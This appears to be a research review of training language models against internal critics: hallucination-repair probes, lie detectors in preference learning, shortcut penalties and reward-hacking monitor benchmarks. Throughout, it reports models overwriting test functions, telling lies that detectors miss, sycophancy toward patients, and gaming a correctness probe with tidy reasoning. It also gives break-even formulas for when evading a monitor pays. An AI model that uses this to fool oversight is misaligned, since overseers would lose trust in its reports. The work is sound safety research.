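After training, the system places one repair directly after the false claim, and the policy continues from there. With the correct year in the text, the policy is more likely to write that the bridge turned fifty in 1987 than in 1985. Gemini then lists and checks the claims in the finished answer and grades the repair. The false sentence stays in the answer, but it counts as resolved if the repair corrects or retracts it.

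### What the 58% consists of

Averages over three training runs, calculated from the figures Prasad and colleagues published for each run, show where the reduction comes from.

| System | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, with no repairs in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with repairs in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
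| The same, after counting what the repairs resolved and damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

Anyone who runs the trained model without the probes gets only the first 10 points. The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of repairs on the rest of the answer. An early correction can prevent later claims that build on the mistake, and it may also make the policy more careful. Much of this effect doesn't depend on training. Prasad and colleagues report in a web summary of the work that the same effect produced a 24.9% reduction when the original Gemma wrote the repairs.

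The original Gemma, with the probes and one repair per flagged claim, reduced false claims by about 31% when all effects are counted. The trained policy reduced them by about 57% under the same conditions, so reinforcement learning added roughly 26 points. Choosing the best of 32 repairs brought the total reduction to 58%.

Some of that gain might have come from imitating good repairs. Prasad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma on the repairs used to build the reward probes. False claims fell by 39% with repairs in the text, but the model by itself made no fewer false claims than before. This was a single run, though it suggests that the policy learned something from the reward that it did not learn from the examples alone.

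In the finished system, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it caught 56 of every 100 false claims and missed 44. Of the 56 it caught, the policy fixed about 12 (22%), retracted about 20 (36%) and mishandled about 24 (42%). In one mishandled case, the policy had invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and its repair was a false claim that the case did not exist.

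The monitor also flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. Gemma left between 29% and 44% of these alone before training, depending on the run, and almost none after. The trained system therefore altered about three true claims for every ten false ones it resolved. The evaluation counts each altered true claim as a new false claim, so the 58% already accounts for them.

The published reward rules may explain this. They include no reward for maintaining a claim, but any correction that passed the text checks earned at least 0.1, however low its probe score. The reward probes' training data also included no repairs of true claims, and so no examples of unnecessary repairs. Developers could add true claims to the repair data and reward the policy for leaving them unchanged.

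### Choosing among several repairs

Best-of-n selection uses the reward probes without any training. The model writes n repairs, and the system finds the most common action among them. It then selects the repair with the highest probe score among those with that action. If 19 of 32 repairs are corrections and 13 are retractions, it uses the highest-scoring correction, even if a retraction scored higher.

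A single repair from the original Gemma resolved about 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Choosing the best of 256 repairs by probe score raised this to 34%, well above the result of choosing by Gemma's own written grades. The trained policy gained less from selection, going from 52% with one repair to 55% with the best of 32, probably because training had already taught it to write repairs that the probes score highly.

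Majority voting made the original Gemma more likely to change true claims that had been wrongly flagged. It left about 37% of these claims alone when it wrote a single repair, but fewer than 1% when it voted over 256 repairs, because the decision to maintain a claim almost never won the vote.

A higher internal score does not always mean a better result. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested a similar kind of selection on a robot model, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The selected actions scored much higher internally than random choices, but the robot's success rate didn't improve. The reward probes for Gemma were trained on graded repairs, which may be why their rankings were more useful.

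### Side effects and cost

Prasad and colleagues also tested the trained policy on ten standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original Gemma (%) | Trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| PIQA | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 72.3 | 73.0 |
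| GPQA | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Most scores barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by two points. The full test has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The original Gemma scored only 23.3% on MATH in this test setup, while Google had reported 83.8%. Prompting or answer extraction may explain the gap, and a setup that misses so many correct answers could also miss some damage from training.

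The policy did not reduce its errors by saying less. Without repairs in the text, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, and Gemini preferred the policy's answers 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison. But in about 3% of answers, a bad early repair contradicted the question's premise, and the policy then kept retracting what it wrote or refused to continue with the subject.

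Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, based on 12.43 hours on 128 chips at $2.40 per chip-hour. Grading the same number of repairs with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,064 in web searches alone. The web summary gives a lower training cost, roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps.

The $3,818 does not include the cost of the labels. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the repairs took about 660,000 more. At the same price, with one paid search per request, the labels would cost about $58,000. The saving on a single run would then be five- to sixfold instead of ninetyfold, though developers could spread the cost of the labels over many runs by reusing the probes.

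### Whether the policy evaded the critic

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, it was easier for the policy to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe. The best evidence is that, by Gemini's grading, the share of caught false claims that a single repair resolved rose from 17% to 52% during training. If the policy had only learned to write text that the probes scored too highly, Gemini's grades should not have risen so much.

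They also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They selected the best of 32 repairs using either the policy's states or the frozen copy's, and about 55% of repairs succeeded either way. This is a weak test, because the majority vote chooses the action without using the probe and 52% of single repairs succeed with no selection. A probe that had stopped working might have lowered the success rate by only a few points.

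The monitoring probes better indicate whether the policy's states stayed readable. They detected 61% of the policy's false claims from its own states after training, compared with 62% for the original model. But training never rewarded the policy for changing the monitor's scores, so this does not show how well a probe would work if it did. The policy's next-token probabilities on factual claims had also changed little, with an average KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token.

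The web summary goes further and says that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison because the critic read a frozen copy of the model, so changing the policy's representations could earn reward only if it also changed the text. To find out which change was easier, researchers would need a matching run in which the critic read the live policy.

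The policy could still have learned to exploit the critic's mistakes through the text it wrote, and the evaluation might not have detected this. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to accept wrong corrections that sound precise, training would make such corrections more common and the evaluation would count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same prompts and tools makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand, with their own web searches, but published no error rate. A different grader or subject experts could test whether the improvement holds.

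More training might also change the result. The policy was still fixing a growing share of its false claims at step 360, so it had not finished adapting to the reward. Prasad and colleagues say the policy could plausibly evade the critic with further optimisation, and that more work is needed to establish how well the frozen copy prevents this.

The task itself may have discouraged evasion. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an essay reviewing research on training with model internals, argues that a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Evasion might be more likely in a task where honest attempts usually fail.

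### Later tests

The same essay says that Goodfire reproduced RLFR on Silico, its platform for training language models. This is evidence that the method can run on a second system, but it comes from the company that developed the method.

Goodfire also extended the approach to other behaviours. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the model to discourage harmful answers. Their critic was a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, and the reward consisted of its score and a KL penalty. On one set of harmful requests, the harmfulness score of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 0.70 to 0.01. The share of safe but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98% to 80%. On requests not used to choose the final version of the model, that share fell from 91% to 67%.

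Unlike the Gemma experiment, this one included a comparison with a live critic. When Fel and colleagues read the live policy without sending a gradient through the score, harmfulness fell as much as it did with the frozen model. A probe fitted to the original model had an AUC of 0.84 after either kind of training, down from 0.87. The AUC was 0.64 after an earlier method that did send a gradient through a probe. The methods differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that blocking the gradient protected the probe more than freezing the model did.

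The models in these tests were small, roughly one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. But larger models may also find more ways to earn reward from a critic's mistakes.

Outside Goodfire, Wong and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used a probe on the live model to penalise a policy for inventing facts in short biographies. The basic version of the penalty failed to reduce the invented facts. The probe had detected 68% of false claims in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned. The reward also favoured detail, so inventing facts could increase it, whereas RLFR rewarded the policy only for repairs.

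## Training with critics of lying and cheating

In many tasks, a model gets more reward for lying or cheating than for honest work unless something catches it, and a critic has to remove that advantage. Researchers have tried such critics on models that mislead users and on models that tamper with the tests for their own code.

### Using a lie detector to label answers

Cheap labellers may prefer a reassuring lie because they don't recognise it as a lie. Experts would notice, but they cost too much to check every answer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a compromise in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers and experts review only those.

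The dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer written by language models. In one example, the system prompt tells an app's assistant that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts something in the prompt, so the labels don't depend on guesses about what the model believes.

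The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reads the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the questions, kept another 5% for evaluation, and used the remaining 58,500 to train the policy. The probe had an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.903 for a detector built on sparse autoencoder features. Its true-positive rate ranged from about 35% to over 99%, depending on where they set the threshold.

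The detector runs only once, over the dataset's fixed answers. Simulated labellers then choose between the two answers to each question. Their choices depend on three rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it catches. The probability that they choose the lie is

P(lie) = σ(R_lie − R_truth)

Labellers therefore choose an undetected lie over the truth with probability σ(1), or 73%, and a detected lie with probability σ(−2), or 12%. The paper also gives 73% for undetected lies, but about 5% for detected ones. A 5% rate would require a reward gap of 3, which is the gap between the two kinds of lie, whereas the gap between a detected lie and the truth is 2. If the labels followed the stated rewards, the labellers chose detected lies more than twice as often as the paper reports.

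DPO trains on the labelled pairs directly. GRPO needs scores for new answers, so Cundy and Gleave first trained a reward model on the pairs. The GRPO policy was trained against this reward model, which had learned from labels the detector influenced, and never against the detector itself.

### When lying pays

If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

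A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying has a higher average reward only when the detector's true-positive rate, t, is below one third. At a rate of 57%, a lie gets an average reward of 0.29, so training should strongly favor honesty. Yet a GRPO policy trained with a 57% detector lied in 93% of its answers.

The calculation assumes that the detection rate stays the same whatever the policy writes. In practice, some lies are easier to catch than others. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the lies in a dataset, which are of two kinds:

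| Kind of lie | Share of all lies | Detection rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 85% | −0.55 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Both together | 100% | 70% | −0.10 |

A policy that lies at random gets less reward than an honest one, but a policy that tells only lies of kind B gets more. The detector therefore has to catch more than a third of every kind of lie the policy might learn to tell, not just most lies overall.

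### Algorithm, detection rate and KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive. Its judgments matched human labels on 91% of a sample of answers. They published detailed results on 100 questions for three of the policies.

| Policy | Detector's true-positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none used | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
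| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the true-positive rate fell below a threshold, which different passages of the paper put at between about 60% and 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model's rate was 22%, so DPO mostly prevented lying from getting worse but did not eliminate it.

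GRPO explores more than DPO. The GRPO policy wrote about 150,000 answers, in groups of eight, and the reward model scored each one. Even if only one answer in a thousand had been a lie that scored well, there would have been about 150 of them, and training would have made such answers more likely. DPO compares two fixed answers to each question, both written by other models. A DPO policy can learn how often labellers prefer lies in general, but its training never scores a new lie. Under the stated rewards, labellers choose the lie in 0.73 − 0.61t of pairs, where t is the detection rate, or 23% at the 82% rate in the table. The DPO policies' deception rates were much closer to this kind of straight line than the GRPO policies' rates were.

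When Cundy and Gleave trained a more accurate reward model, using the exact rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices, the detector needed a true-positive rate above about 75% to produce an honest policy, up from about 60%. The new reward model was better at identifying the lies the detector missed, so it gave the policy more incentive to tell them. When the detector misses very few lies, the reward model has few examples to learn from. Part of the honesty at high detection rates may therefore come from the reward model's failure to learn which lies go undetected, and a larger model that learns from fewer examples could lose this protection.

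The KL penalty limits how far exploration can go. If β is the weight of the penalty and π₀ the reference model, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

An undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth, so training can multiply the odds of lying rather than telling the truth by up to e^(1/β). This is about 148 at β = 0.2, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. If the reference model's odds of telling such a lie are 1 to 100,000, the best policy would tell it about 0.1% of the time at β = 0.2, 18% at β = 0.1, and almost always at β = 0.05. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the results fit the pattern. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO policies gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. β mattered much less with a detector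 that caught 91% of lies. For DPO, β made no clear difference.

The protection depends on an honest reference model. Cundy and Gleave used a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to be honest, and it rarely lied even after fine-tuning on the labellers' choices. They also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong KL penalty, since recent training recipes use smaller and smaller penalties.

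### What the detector saves

Experts could check answers at random instead of using a detector. The same break-even point applies, so they would have to check more than a third of all answers to remove the policy's incentive to lie. For 120,000 answers, that is over 40,000 checks. If one answer in ten is a lie, experts would need to label about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies, enough to train a detector with an 80% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate. That detector would flag 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest answers for review. The total would be 18,000 expert labels, less than half as many as random checking requires, but this holds only if the policy doesn't learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

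Developers could save more by skipping the review and treating every flag as a lie. A wrongly flagged honest answer then earns −1, so with a false-positive rate of f, the truth earns an average of 1 − 2f. Lying pays when

t < (1 + 2f)/3

A false-positive rate of 10% raises the break-even detection rate from 33% to 40%. In preliminary GRPO runs, this method produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies. Above 90%, deception increased again as false positives became common, so the most sensitive threshold may not be the safest without expert review.

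### A critic of shortcuts

A model that has the facts in its prompt can always answer truthfully, but it may not be able to write a correct program. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. As in Wong and colleagues' coding task, the models earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. They could also exploit the same loophole by replacing the function that runs the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

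Cheating developed in the same three phases in five runs of each model. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models replaced the tests in many rollouts, but their programs usually failed the replacements. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, now with versions that always passed, and this soon dominated training.

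Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because the models rarely earned reward honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and both models returned to cheating sooner as the limit was lowered from 50 to 10.

The critic is a direction for taking shortcuts, built from 60 pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with programming. In one pair, the speaker's score depends on closing support tickets. The speaker decides to close them without fixing anything in one sentence and to fix the underlying problem in the other. As is usual for contrastive pairs, the direction is the average difference in activations between the two sides. It ranked all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but so did directions for deception and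 for awareness of being evaluated, so this test could not show which was best for detecting cheating on code. On the models' own programs, the shortcut direction separated cheats from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57, and the deception and evaluation directions tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut direction did.

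#### Which activations the critic reads

According to the paper's description of the training method, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but this can't be right if the method works as reported. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so all 16 rollouts of a prompt would get the same score. The method compares each score with the group's average, so every difference would be zero and the penalty would never apply.

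Elsewhere, Wu and Tang describe projecting each rollout's activations onto the direction, plot a separate score for each rollout, and show that the penalty changes the outcome of training. The critic must therefore read at least one token of the response. It most likely reads the last token, because Wu and Tang used the last token of each sentence to build the direction, but they do not say which token the critic reads.

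#### How the penalty works

Let s_i be the shortcut score of rollout i, averaged over layers at 60 to 75% of the model's depth. The method first measures how unusual the score is within its group:

z_i = (s_i − s̄)/max(sd, 0.1)

where s̄ and sd are the group's mean and standard deviation. Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward, so the policy earns no bonus for pushing its score ever lower. Wu and Tang tried two versions of the penalty, with r_i as the original reward:

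- additive: r_i − α max(z_i, 0)
- multiplicative: r_i [1 − ασ(z_i)] if z_i is positive, and r_i otherwise

GRPO then computes advantages from the changed rewards. Suppose every cheat in a group of 16 rollouts has the same high score and every honest rollout has the same low one. A cheat would earn 3.5 points without a penalty, and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5.

| Cheats among 16 rollouts | z for each cheat | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
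|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 2.35 | 1.26 | −0.98 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 2.98 | 1.53 | −0.45 |

The additive penalty shrinks as cheating spreads, because cheats no longer stand out in their group. At α = 1, the multiplicative penalty leaves a cheat ahead of an honest failure in every row of the table, and would put it behind only in groups with three cheats or fewer. At α = 2, the setting Wu and Tang chose, the multiplier is negative for every above-average score, so the reward for a cheat becomes a penalty, although they describe the method as discounting rewards. The reversal probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when they raised α from 1 to 2.

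In practice, scores vary among rollouts that cheat, so if all 16 in a group cheat, roughly half score below the average and keep their full reward. Likewise, if none cheat, roughly half score above the average and lose theirs. Penalizing honest rollouts seems to have mostly added noise. In training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of test problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it.

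#### Results against steering and an outside judge

Wu and Tang compared the penalty with two alternatives. The first, steering, removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its rollouts. The second was a penalty from an outside judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each rollout and decided whether it exploited the evaluator. They measured cheating on test problems where the model could still replace the tests, and solving ability on problems where it could not.

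| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Outside judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative penalty also cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. It clearly did better than steering, but its lead over the judge is less certain. Wu and Tang chose α using Phi-4-mini's results, but gave the judge a deliberately general prompt that did not mention replacing tests. They also did not report how much the results of these comparisons varied between runs.

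They also checked whether training had moved the shortcut direction. Directions rebuilt from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. But those models were trained without the penalty, so the check does not show whether the direction stays reliable when training rewards the policy for lowering its score.

### Three benchmarks of monitors

Wong, Engels and Nanda published the first of three related benchmarks, *Steering RL Training*, in December 2025. It uses the coding task in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the test function. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run, usually within 100 steps, and then cheated on about 79% of test problems.

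The benchmark paired several monitors with two interventions. One subtracted 3 points, the full reward for correct code, from each flagged rollout, and the other excluded flagged rollouts from the update. When the flags were perfectly accurate, both interventions reduced cheating to below 1%, and the trained models solved slightly more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

A linear probe was nearly as effective. Penalties based on the probe prevented cheating in all three runs, even though it classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time failed to prevent cheating in one of three runs, but three runs are too few to show that the probe was better. When the probe was used to discard rollouts instead of penalizing them, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. With an outside judge that was right only about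 half the time, it learned to cheat in two of three.

The monitor's accuracy affected coding ability more clearly than it affected cheating. Across the runs, models trained with more accurate monitors tended to have better final performance, with correlations of 0.83 for discarding flagged examples and 0.75 for penalizing them. A false flag removes an honest example under discarding and punishes good code under penalties. At equal accuracy, models trained with discarding scored about 2.3 percentage points higher at solving problems than those trained with penalties.

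*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* added a medical task and again found that the best interventions did about as well as training without a loophole. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues published a much larger study, with ten runs of each setup, twice as many training steps for the coding task, and the biography task as a third setting. The results were less encouraging, as the model learned to cheat in most coding runs despite a penalty from a standard probe or an outside judge.

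#### Why the larger study found weaker protection

One reason is that the two probes had different training data. The first benchmark's probe learned from examples of cheating on the same kind of coding task. The standard probe in the larger study learned from general examples of deception, because developers may not know in advance how a policy will cheat. On validation data from the coding task, this probe caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of other rollouts, while the judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

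The break-even calculation for a simulated monitor extends to any detection rate. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. With a 3-point penalty, a cheat earns 3.5 − 3t on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3f. Cheating pays when

t < 1 − p + f

The policy initially solved about 20% of the problems, so the probe would have had to catch about 90% of cheats, and the judge about 84%. Both fell well short, so cheating would have earned more reward than honest attempts even if their accuracy had stayed the same. Doubling the penalty would have halved the 1 − p part of the requirement from about 80% to 40%, lowering the required catch rate to about 50% for the probe and 44% for the judge.

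Wong and colleagues found, however, that monitors became less accurate during training as policies learned to cheat in ways they missed. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher initial accuracy. The simulated errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. The break-even formula describes a monitor with random errors well, but like Cundy and Gleave's one-third rule, it is too optimistic for a real one.

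Discarding rollouts can fail even when the monitor is perfect. In 4 of 10 runs, the policy learned to cheat even though training discarded every successful cheat. The labels counted a rollout as cheating only if it successfully overwrote the tests and its program was wrong. Some rollouts overwrote the tests but contained a correct program, so they kept their full reward and the policy learned to overwrite tests. Only a hint of this problem appeared in the three runs on the first benchmark. A monitor trained to flag every attempt, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, should avoid the problem.

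Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheats from three unmonitored runs of the coding task. It detected 92% of cheats in held-out data and suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. But they tested this probe only on an easier set of problems, of which the policy initially solved 38%, and cheating is less common on these problems even without the probe.

#### Probes against text monitors

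In the medical task, a patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The policy earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 if it gets the answer wrong but agrees with the patient. A standard sycophancy probe caught only 18% of the sycophantic answers and did not reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, added easier questions and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. With these changes, the probe caught 75% of the sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of the others. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, even though many good answers were discarded. An improved judge did about as well.

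On the biography task, by contrast, an improved probe lowered the share of biographies full of invented facts by only about 9 percentage points, while a stronger judge with a lower threshold lowered it by 86 points. The policy trained with that judge still wrote less accurate biographies than a policy trained without the extra reward for detail.

The choice of judge mattered more than the judges' initial test results suggested. On the coding task, four judges scored similarly before training, but policies trained under GLM 5.1, one of the more capable judges, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

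Jiang and colleagues compared activations and text more directly by using several monitors as penalties on the same coding agent. When the penalty came from a classifier based on word frequencies, the classifier's AUC on the agent's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and 46% of those solutions were cheats. Their activation probe, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. But a different text monitor, which used 22 features of the program's structure and constants, kept cheating at 1.2% of passing solutions after the same number of steps. In this case, activations had an advantage over a weak text monitor but not over reading the program itself.

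They also tried a probe that reads the agent's states after the agent is asked whether it responded truthfully. At a penalty weight of 2, 15.5% of passing solutions were cheats with this probe, compared with 2.4% with the probe that reads the agent's states while it writes its code. At a weight of 10, both probes kept the share below 5%. At a weight of 0.5, the share was unacceptably high with both, though lower with the probe that uses the added question (53%) than with the other (81%).

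### Conditions that favoured honest behaviour

The experiments differ most consistently in how easily the policy can earn reward honestly. In Cundy and Gleave's dataset, the truth always earns 1 point, so a detector with random errors needs to catch only a third of lies. In the coding task, most honest attempts fail, and by the same kind of calculation a detector would need to catch about 80% of cheating attempts, even with no false alarms. Wu and Tang found less cheating on easier problems, as did Wong and colleagues. Developers may therefore gain as much from giving the policy problems it can solve as from improving the critic.

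The penalty also has to make misconduct worth less than an honest failure. Once cheating became common, Wu and Tang's successful setting met this condition, unlike their weaker ones. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that penalties smaller than the reward for passing had little effect. Strong penalties are safer when the critic makes few mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied a fixed penalty using the true record of whether each rollout had cheated. The penalty preserved task performance better than inoculation prompting, which asks the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes that request afterwards. Higher penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. A learned critic can't provide such accurate labels, so these reductions are closer to an upper limit on what it could achieve.

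Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. It determined whether the model was honest or lied when Cundy and Gleave's detector missed about a third of lies, but it mattered little when the detector missed a tenth. Jiang and colleagues used an accurate probe and a strong probe penalty, and reduced cheating from 91% to 3% of passing solutions with a KL weight of only 0.0001. A KL penalty may therefore be most useful when the critic is mediocre.

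Where the KL penalty applies may also matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* uses no critic, but penalises changes in the model's predictions on the prompt's tokens and leaves the response free. On three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and solving ability stayed the same or improved. Swapping prompt activations between models also transferred or reduced cheating, which suggests that how a model represents the task affects whether it cheats. Developers could combine this penalty with a critic that reads the response.

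Limited exploration helped in the lying experiments because it kept DPO from discovering new lies that would be rewarded, but it also prevents DPO from finding new solutions to hard programming problems. Cundy and Gleave's dataset doesn't measure answer quality, so their results don't show how much useful learning developers would give up by choosing DPO.

Training the critic on the misconduct that the policy learns seems to help too. Jiang and colleagues labelled over 170,000 attempts by the same model on the same kind of problem, and their probe worked as a penalty on the live policy, while Wong and colleagues' general deception probe did not. The two experiments also differed in the penalty, the length of training and the prompt, in which Jiang and colleagues told their agent to pass the tests by any means. A fair test would train both probes on one model and use each with the same penalty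 in the same coding task.

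## How training spoils a critic, and how to notice

A critic that passed every test before training can still fail during it, because each update changes the policy whose text or activations the critic scores. The table lists five ways this happens to a critic that scores lying, when the policy is trained to lower that score.

| Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Updates shift the activations, and the critic's weights no longer fit them | Scores change on text that has stayed the same | Run stored labelled answers through the current policy and recompute the AUC |
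| Learning a style | In the critic's training data, honesty went along with a way of writing | Scores improve while rollouts grow alike in wording or layout | Score pairs of answers that differ only in style |
| Excess caution | Hedging, refusing or saying less also lowers the score | Fewer claims, more refusals, lower task success | Track usefulness on harmless prompts and solvable tasks |
| New situations | The policy meets subjects or finds strategies that the labelled data lacks | The share of flagged rollouts jumps or collapses in one domain | Label a fresh sample from each domain |
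| Evasion | Lying still earns reward, and only the critic score costs anything | The score falls and the rate of lying doesn't | Measure lying without the critic |

Evasion is the most dangerous of the five, since the critic score alone makes it look like success.

Drift affects critics that read the live policy, and a frozen copy helps to measure it. Write c₀ for a score computed from the original model's states and c_t for one computed from the current policy's. With "old" for rollouts from the start of training, "new" for current ones and a bar for an average, the change in the score splits into two parts:

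c̄_t(new) − c̄₀(old) = [c̄₀(new) − c̄₀(old)] + [c̄_t(new) − c̄₀(new)]

The first bracket is the effect of different text, and the second is the effect of different activations on the same text. Suppose the average score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the new rollouts score 0.35 when run through the frozen copy. Then 0.05 of the fall comes from changes in what the policy writes, and 0.25 comes from changes in how it represents that text. The lower score could still be correct, since the policy's reasons for writing the text may also have changed, but developers should label some rollouts before trusting it.

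A badly chosen measure can make excess caution look like improved accuracy. If false claims per answer fall from four to two while answers shrink from 40 claims to 20, the policy still gets 10% of its claims wrong.

### A correctness probe that rewarded a style

Style learning is easiest to see where a program can check every answer. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small course project at Stanford, used Countdown puzzles, in which the model has to write an equation that reaches a target number using each of three or four given whole numbers once.

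Their model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had learned to solve a little over half the puzzles through reinforcement learning on the checker's verdicts. A linear probe on its activations at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98. The students then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's probability of a correct answer as the only reward. The checker still recorded accuracy but did not affect training.

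| Step | Average probe score | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% | 0.23 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% | 0.26 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% | 0.37 |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points while the probe came to rate almost every answer correct, though for about 20 steps nothing looked wrong. The drop was 31 points in a separate evaluation that counted only the first answer in each rollout.

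A second run started from an earlier version of the model, before any reinforcement learning, and accuracy began falling immediately. In 20 steps, it fell from 29.8% to 19.0% while the probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.86. The probe had been trained on the later model's activations, which may be why it failed sooner on the earlier one.

To find out what the policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven stock features appeared in each rollout's written reasoning, including the phrase "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. They compared two policies that had started from the same model, one trained on the checker and one on the probe. In the checker-trained policy, 15% of rollouts had three or more of these features, and the count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. In the probe-trained policy, every rollout had at least three, and the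 correlation was only 0.03. One of these rollouts worked through the puzzle in orderly steps and then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, as its answer for a target of 25.

The probe had been trained on solutions in which tidy reasoning and right answers tended to occur together, so its score rose with both. The policy rambled and gave many answers in the first run but committed early to one in the second, so developers could not easily have guessed which habit to watch for. Both runs ended with a probe score of about 0.99.

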